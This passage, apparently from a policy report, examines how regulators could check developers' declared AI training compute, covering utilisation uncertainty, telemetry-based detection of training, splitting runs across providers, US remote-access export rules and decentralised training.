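The implied utilisation is 3.8 × 10²⁵ divided by 1.1 × 10²⁶, or about 35%. A regulator with only the delivery record could not have ruled out that training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York. The parameter formula gives less than 40% of that threshold.

Meta's utilisation figures are higher, at 38–43%, because they cover only the time when training was running. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta reports for the main configuration of 16,384 chips, the run would have needed 26.3 million chip-hours, 4.5 million fewer than the model card lists. Interruptions account for much of the difference. Meta counted 466 of them in 54 days and says that more than 90% of the elapsed time was useful training, so the run could have needed up to 29.2 million chip-hours. The remaining hours may have gone to post-training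 or other work that the formula leaves out.

The smaller models show how unsafe it is to carry a utilisation figure from one run to another. The table assumes 15 trillion training tokens for each of them, in line with the model card:

| Model | H100-hours (million) | Upper limit at peak speed (FLOP) | Parameter formula (FLOP) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 14% |
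| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 35% |

Meta trained all three models on the same type of chip. Yet a regulator that assumed 40% utilisation for the 70B model would have estimated almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, and might have accused Meta of failing to declare a model that was probably well below the European threshold. An invoice might also show only a single order of 39.3 million chip-hours, in which case the regulator would depend on the developer to say how many went to each model.

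### Why the same hours can mean different totals

Utilisation is the largest source of error. Erben and colleagues consider 20–60% typical, and across that range the same invoice can correspond to amounts of training compute that differ by a factor of three.

Chips also sometimes do the same work twice. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. A developer short of memory can discard them and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter for each token to the usual six, so in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP by the formula, the chips execute about 1.33 × 10²⁵. If crashes then force the developer to repeat an eighth of the work, the total rises to 1.5 × 10²⁵. Meta managed memory well enough to avoid this recomputation when it pre-trained Llama 3.1 on texts of up to about 8,000 tokens.

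Baker and colleagues treat such duplication as a problem that compute accounting has to solve. Even a perfect count of executed operations would be 50% higher than this developer's honest declaration, unless the law counted repeated work. A dishonest developer that trained with 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP and repeated nothing could claim that a quarter of the operations were recomputation and declare 10²⁵ FLOP.

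The number format matters because an H100 can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Erben and colleagues would count every operation equally, whatever its precision, since the format makes little difference to a model's capability at a given FLOP total. Suppose an invoice shows 7.4 million H100-hours. If the developer trained with 16-bit numbers at 35% utilisation, it used about 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it trained with 8-bit numbers at 30% of the higher peak, it used 1.6 × 10²⁵. The same invoice could therefore reflect a total below the European threshold or one well above it. For chips that run several jobs in different formats, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the format with the fewest bits. Applied to Llama 3.1 405B, that rule would raise the upper limit to 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost six times the estimate from the parameter formula.

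An invoice may include hours that contributed nothing to the final model. Erben and colleagues would exclude experiments and abandoned branches of a run from the training compute, but the provider still bills for them. If a developer claims that it abandoned a branch, the regulator would need to verify this, because some developers train several branches in parallel and then merge their parameters. A branch that contributed to the final model should count.

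It is also not always clear which computation counts as training. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and 10¹¹ to learn from it. They would count both, because the moves depended on the model's current state and would have been much less useful for training another model. A tool that perfectly recognised parameter updates would therefore have detected about 0.2% of the relevant computation. Language models trained by reinforcement learning also generate answers, which is inference, before they learn from them. Synthetic data raises the same difficulty, because Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computation used to generate it towards the training total.

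### Comparing several estimates

Erben and colleagues recommend comparing an estimate of training compute based on hardware with one based on parameters. For 23 models with enough public data, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Honest estimates can differ by as much as a factor of two, so a discrepancy of that size is poor evidence of fraud.

One proposal is to base the legal result on the geometric mean of the two estimates, the square root of their product. If a developer's estimates are 9 × 10²⁴ and 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the mean is about 1.06 × 10²⁵, and the model is above the European threshold. This at least prevents the developer from choosing the more convenient estimate.

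The comparison doesn't detect careful fraud, even if a provider's invoice fixes the hours. The developer can choose a token count and a utilisation figure that each give the total it wants to declare. The two estimates will then agree exactly, which honest estimates rarely do.

Energy use could supply a third estimate. Erben and colleagues suggest calculating the hours the chips ran from the energy consumption that developers must document. This works only if the energy was metered. Meta's model card lists the H100's power rating of 700 watts, which over 30.84 million hours gives 21.6 gigawatt-hours before cooling and other overheads. A regulator who divided that total by the power rating would get 30.84 million hours again, even if the declared hours were wrong.

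### Telling training from other work

Several groups have tried to identify training from how chips behave, which would let a regulator exclude the hours spent on other jobs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They sampled these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. In the main test, it missed about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy fell to 43–87%.

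A cloud company could collect these readings without slowing its customers' jobs or seeing their code, and a customer that only rents the chips has no access to the system that reports them. The delivery record could therefore include the share of hours that looked like training. However, regulators and providers would disagree about how sensitive to make the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms to catch every training run, while a provider would rather not flag legitimate customers.

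A provider that wanted to help the developer could also replace the readings with a recording of innocent work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* gives this as the reason to use a current sensor that the auditor owns. The sensor is about as accurate as the built-in readings, but evading it requires changing the computation itself. The disguises tested in the paper slowed training by 28–69%. The tests used one H200 and models of up to 21 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to a large cluster.

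A power meter for a whole site can also detect training, because the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging data, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a method that tracks this rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a full day, it detected at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise. The method still needs testing on power data from a real site, where other jobs with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

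In small-scale training, the most effective way to hide from the site meter required 93–267% more compute to reach the same quality. If that held for large models, a developer would need between 5.8 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to get the benefit of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training while hiding it. The additional chip-hours would appear on an honest provider's invoice, and the developer would have to explain them as something else. Using classification and billing records together therefore provides a stronger check than using either alone.

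Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that classifying work from measurements such as power use would probably be difficult against a determined government, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The 2026 results are encouraging for the easier case of a company trying to hide training from a regulator. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the signatures of training and inference may become harder to separate as the two converge, which could make the distinction less useful. When a developer isn't hiding anything, classification errors of a few per cent matter much less than not knowing how fast the chips were training.

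### How close to the threshold a record can decide

A regulator can still reach some conclusions from hours alone if it allows wide enough margins. The table applies the H100's peak speeds and the 20–60% utilisation range to the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, on the assumption that the record includes every chip used for the run.

| H100-hours on record | Is the run above 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
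| Under 1.4 million | No, even at the 8-bit peak speed |
| 1.4–2.8 million | No, if the developer trained with 16-bit numbers |
| 2.8–4.7 million | No, if it used 16-bit numbers and utilisation was below 60% |
| 4.7–14 million | Unclear without a better figure for utilisation |
| Over 14 million | Yes, if all the hours went to one run with utilisation of at least 20% |

At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a developer could spend anywhere from $3.5 million to $35 million without a regulator being able to tell from the invoice alone whether it had crossed the threshold. For the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, every figure for hours in the table is ten times as high. Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million GPU-hours would fall just inside the third row, so a regulator could have concluded that it was below the threshold only by ruling out utilisation above about 90%. That assumption is easy to accept, but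 most of the developers with a reason to cheat would be in the fourth row.

A reliable figure for training speed would narrow this range the most. Trustworthy meters on the chips could provide it, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes such meters for compute accounting. The meters would have to count arithmetic operations. Clock cycles, one of the measures the paper mentions, would be less informative because a chip's clock keeps running while the chip waits for data.

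Until such chips exist, a regulator could time a short stretch of the declared training on the same type of hardware. If this test had confirmed Meta's figure of 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the upper limit for Llama 3.1 405B would have fallen from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 17% above the parameter estimate. For a run with the same speed and a similar share of lost time, the range in which it is unclear whether the run passed the European threshold would shrink to between 6.9 and 8.1 million chip-hours.

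A dishonest developer might supply a deliberately slow version of its software for the test. The regulator could avoid this problem by assuming the best achievable utilisation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but they list estimating it as an open research problem. The regulator could also compare the test with the real run. If a network tap or power meter had recorded a step every five seconds during training, but the software took eight seconds per step in the test on the same number of chips, the regulator would know that the developer had supplied the wrong version.

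## Whether compute bought elsewhere can be found

Even an exact conversion from chip-hours to FLOP covers only recorded chips. A developer may own other chips, or rent them from a company the regulator has never dealt with. Every filing could be true and the declared total still far too low. No provider has to lie, so penalties for joint misreporting don't prevent this.

### Splitting a run into small accounts

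If providers report only their large customers, a large developer has a reason to pose as several small ones. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this "compute structuring". The term comes from banking, where structuring means splitting a cash deposit to keep each part below the amount that banks must report.

Suppose providers must report any customer that reaches the earlier limit of 690,000 H100-hours in 90 days. A developer has three subsidiaries, and each rents 600,000 hours from every one of four providers. The twelve accounts are each below the limit, but together they add up to 7.2 million hours, or just over 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

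| What is known | Largest total for one customer (H100-hours) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider knows the name on the account | 600,000 | No provider files |
| Each provider also knows who ultimately owns the customer | 1.8 million | All four file |
| The regulator adds up the filings by owner | 7.2 million | The total is above the European threshold |

Ownership information would not be enough if the developer rented from twelve providers instead of four. Each would see only 600,000 hours, and none would file. The regulator could lower the limit, but that would reduce small customers' privacy. It could instead require providers to keep ownership records for smaller customers too, and to answer when it asks about a particular company. The second option seems better suited to checking declarations, because the regulator usually knows which developer it wants to ask about.

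An owner's total may cover several models and other work, so the regulator would still need the run identifiers from the matching procedure to divide the total among them. Once the regulator has the total, it can ask about every hour that has no identifier.

Two-sided verification doesn't cover chips that the developer owns, because there is no rental to report. The regulator would have to learn about those from a register of clusters or from chip sellers.

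### The American rule on remote access

The closest working precedent is a US export rule. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but until recently a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a third country. The US government had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley Rein.

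The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, narrowed that exception on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

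The limit is 12,000,000 units of aggregate "total processing performance", as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. For an AI chip, this measure is the peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works with. At the H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the limit corresponds to

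12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

At 40% utilisation, that many H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and would need 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Few developers would wait that long. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. But with 8-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, the same chips would take about 257 days, just short of nine months.

The American limit applies to how much computing power a customer can use at once, whereas the European threshold applies to the total used over a whole run. A company could therefore stay below the American limit and eventually exceed the European threshold. Using several data centres would let it do so faster, so the American rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which can be connected purely digitally. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites connected closely enough to work as one, with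 common resources and copies of the same data.

That definition clearly covers one operator's connected sites, but it may not cover competing cloud companies linked only by a customer's training software. If it doesn't, a customer could rent just under the limit from each of four such companies and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three months.

### What operators have to find out

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including whether companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. The rule also covers indirect access to the chips, so an operator can't safely ignore resale by its customers. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so it is risky not to ask.

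If a data centre starts serving a covered company above the limit after its chips arrive, its owner or operator also needs a licence, even if they had no part in buying the chips. Owners and operators whose data centres were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

The operator may also have to know what the customer is using the compute for, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop shows its visitors. A customer training a language model therefore has a reason to say it is training a recommender system.

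The rule controls access by certain countries' companies and does not verify anyone's training declaration. An American or European developer could rent 100,000 chips without a licence under it. But an operator has to check all its large customers to find out which have a Chinese parent, so many operators will collect the ownership information that a regulator would need to add up a split run. They would still need legal permission, or an obligation, to share it for that purpose.

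### Customer identification and the limits of European law

Executive Order 14110 had placed a similar duty on American cloud companies, requiring them to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models and report the training to the Commerce Department. That duty ended with the order, but a January 2026 rule on chip exports in the Federal Register (2026) keeps the idea. It requires the recipients of certain chips exported to China to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

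Erben and colleagues suggest identifying cloud customers who rent more than a set amount of compute. The records could include a customer's corporate structure, its beneficial owners, and the purpose of the rental. A regulator could request them when it suspects that a developer is offering an undeclared model in the Union, or it could require providers to report suspicious cases without being asked.

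The main obstacle is that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues conclude that the Union would have to enforce its law abroad or cooperate with other governments, particularly the United States. The American rule reaches further because it applies to the chips wherever they are. The US government can also put pressure on other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

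The European Union has more influence over developers, who need to comply with its law to sell their models there. It could require a developer to list every provider it used and authorise each one to answer the AI Office's questions. This would overcome the confidentiality objection for the providers on the list. To find a provider the developer left off, the AI Office would have to ask companies that have no connection with the declaration, and most of their data centres are beyond its reach. An agreement with the United States could help, since many of the largest cloud companies are American.

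### Why slow connections no longer keep a run in one place

Until recently, splitting a large training run among providers was impractical because the chips exchanged so much data that they had to be close together on a very fast network. A regulator that watched the few largest clusters would therefore have seen nearly every run that mattered.

When many machines train a model together, each usually calculates how the parameters should change, based on its share of the data. The machines exchange these changes after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that each exchange would take about eight days for a model with 671 billion parameters, over ordinary home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Training would need about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

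Low-communication methods make the exchanges rarer and smaller. In DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2023), each machine or cluster trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the accumulated change. This reduces traffic about 500-fold with a small loss in performance. Developers can also compress what they send.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined both techniques to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Each participant trained for 30 steps between exchanges, then divided its changes to the model into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. This shrank a full set of changes from about 288 gigabytes to 2, which a 60-megabit connection could upload in under five minutes.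 Participants saved most of what they left out and added it to later exchanges.

Splitting a run still takes more compute. Epoch AI cites results for DiLoCo in which going from one group of machines to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much for the same performance. If the loss grows steadily with each doubling of the number of groups, a run split among four providers would need about 1.3 times as much. A run that costs $17.5 million in one place would then cost over $5 million more, which is roughly the gain from under-declaring assumed in the earlier example of joint misreporting. A developer that wanted only to avoid the European duties might therefore find it cheaper to comply, although faster connections between the providers could reduce the loss.

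Large companies also split runs among their own data centres, partly because one site may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company might spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a run would be easy to notice, since the sites would be enormous and have one owner. A regulator would have difficulty finding a much smaller run, a little above 10²⁵ FLOP, on chips from providers that don't know about one another.

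### How large decentralised runs have become

In decentralised training, independent owners contribute chips to a shared run. This is the form of training closest to a decentralised compute marketplace. The totals below come from the formula C ≈ 6ND.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the European threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 0.6% |
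| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.9% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 4.8% |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.3% |

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind at the time. Pluralis's July run was 18 times smaller. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than was used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4.

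It also found that the compute used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If that growth continued from Covenant-72B, a decentralised run would cross the European threshold in about spring 2027, years before one caught up with the frontier. But the two 2026 runs in the table don't suggest such rapid growth, since Covenant-72B is within the range Epoch AI gave for 2025 and Pluralis-8B is below it.

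Enough participants may be willing to join a much larger run. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. It thinks decentralised training at the frontier is technically feasible but doubts anyone will assemble enough chips for it this decade.

The type of hardware matters to a regulator as much as the total compute. Pluralis-8B was trained mostly on consumer chips, across 330 machines that joined and left over 40 days. *Agora* (2026), by Pluralis Research, reports that this was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. For a model of this size, that is about the useful work of 22 H100s at 40% utilisation, and at that rate it would take 36 years to reach the European threshold.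 Covenant-72B was much larger because each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips whose sales leave records that a regulator could trace.

Open runs of this kind are also difficult to hide, because they depend on strangers joining. In Covenant-72B, participants uploaded their model updates to storage that everyone in the network could find. A validator program tested whether samples of the updates improved the model, and whether they helped more with the data assigned to the participant who uploaded them than with other data. Each accepted update represented up to 11.8 million tokens, or about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so an observer could estimate the run's training compute by counting accepted updates. The estimate would be rough, because the validator checked that the updates were useful and didn't count the operations used to produce them.

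A developer with something to hide would more likely use the same methods privately, on chips it rented from several companies. Kryś and colleagues therefore conclude that low-communication training makes customer identification more important. They also expect a wider range of developers to be able to train models somewhat behind the frontier. In their more speculative scenario, a fully decentralised network would have nobody in charge who could shut a model down. Current networks haven't reached that point, since Covenant AI and Pluralis Research are organisations that a regulator can contact.

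### Looking for undeclared runs from outside

When customer records are incomplete, a regulator can look for large clusters using public announcements, satellite images, electricity use or records of large chip sales, all of which Erben and colleagues discuss. These methods work best for very large sites. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days needs about 3,250 H100s at 40% utilisation, which would draw about 2.3 megawatts before cooling. The largest AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts, so a site of this size would be hard to notice, especially if the chips were split among four buildings.

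Records of chip sales are a better source because they don't depend on the size of the building. Under the November rule, exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American-owned buyers are exempt, but only if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The licence records and exporters' reports should show who bought many of the chips in those countries, but not who rents them afterwards. Most chip sellers are outside the Union, so the AI Office would depend on other governments for the data.

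Informants could reveal a split run whose parts look harmless. Staff at each provider might see only an ordinary customer, but the engineers who made the sites work together would know about all of them. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Union's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator consider whether employees of developers and cloud companies need further protection.

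The regulator can also start from the finished model. An unexpectedly good model may have had more compute than its developer declared. Erben and colleagues suggest using this for spot checks of models declared well below the threshold. The method doesn't require access to any data centre, but the benchmark results that Lidin and colleagues collected show how inaccurate it can be:

| Model | Training compute by the formula (FLOP) | MMLU (general knowledge) | HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) |
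|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7% | 76.2% |
| Consilience, first run | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Consilience used more than three times as much compute as Llama 2 7B, but its MMLU score was no better than guessing among the four answers. Covenant-72B slightly outperformed Llama 2 70B on MMLU with a little over half the compute, but did worse on HellaSwag. A regulator that relied on MMLU alone would have greatly underestimated the compute for Consilience and overestimated it for Covenant-72B. Differences in data and training methods can easily hide the 30% understatement that would matter just above the threshold. A model that performed as if it had used 20 times its declared compute would deserve an investigation, though the developer might have trained it on a stronger model's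 output.

Starting from the model is much easier for the regulator than searching the world for suspicious clusters. The European duties apply to models that developers place on the Union's market, so customers there will know that the model exists, even if nobody declared it. The AI Office can ask for its training compute under Article 53 and then check where the developer obtained the chips. This approach wouldn't reveal a model that a company kept for its own use.

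### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The smaller the run the regulator wants to rule out by listing chips and their users, the more complete the list must be. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in December 2025. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 3,250 H100s, or 0.02% of that stock, so the list would have to be at least 99.98% complete to exclude one. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the scale of the current leaders, it would have to be about 98% complete. That would still be difficult, but it might be possible with American cooperation, because a few companies make most of the chips and own many of the largest clusters.

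A complete list may be unnecessary if the regulator only wants to find most split runs by developers it already knows. It could test this by hiring a team to rent chips through several subsidiaries and providers, then asking investigators to identify the common owner from the providers' records. The team wouldn't have to train a large model. If the providers applied a special reporting limit of 690 hours instead of 690,000 during the test, the team could reproduce the earlier example with 7,200 chip-hours, for about $18,000. The team should also try resellers and companies with no formal tie to the developer, since these are most likely to defeat an ownership check.

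Researchers would also have to find out how finely a developer can split a large run before the loss in performance makes splitting pointless. Kryś and colleagues list the "smallest 'useful unit of compute'" for decentralised training among their open questions. If each part needs a thousand data-centre chips, a reporting threshold for providers can catch it. If eight chips are enough, any threshold low enough to catch the parts would also cover thousands of ordinary customers.
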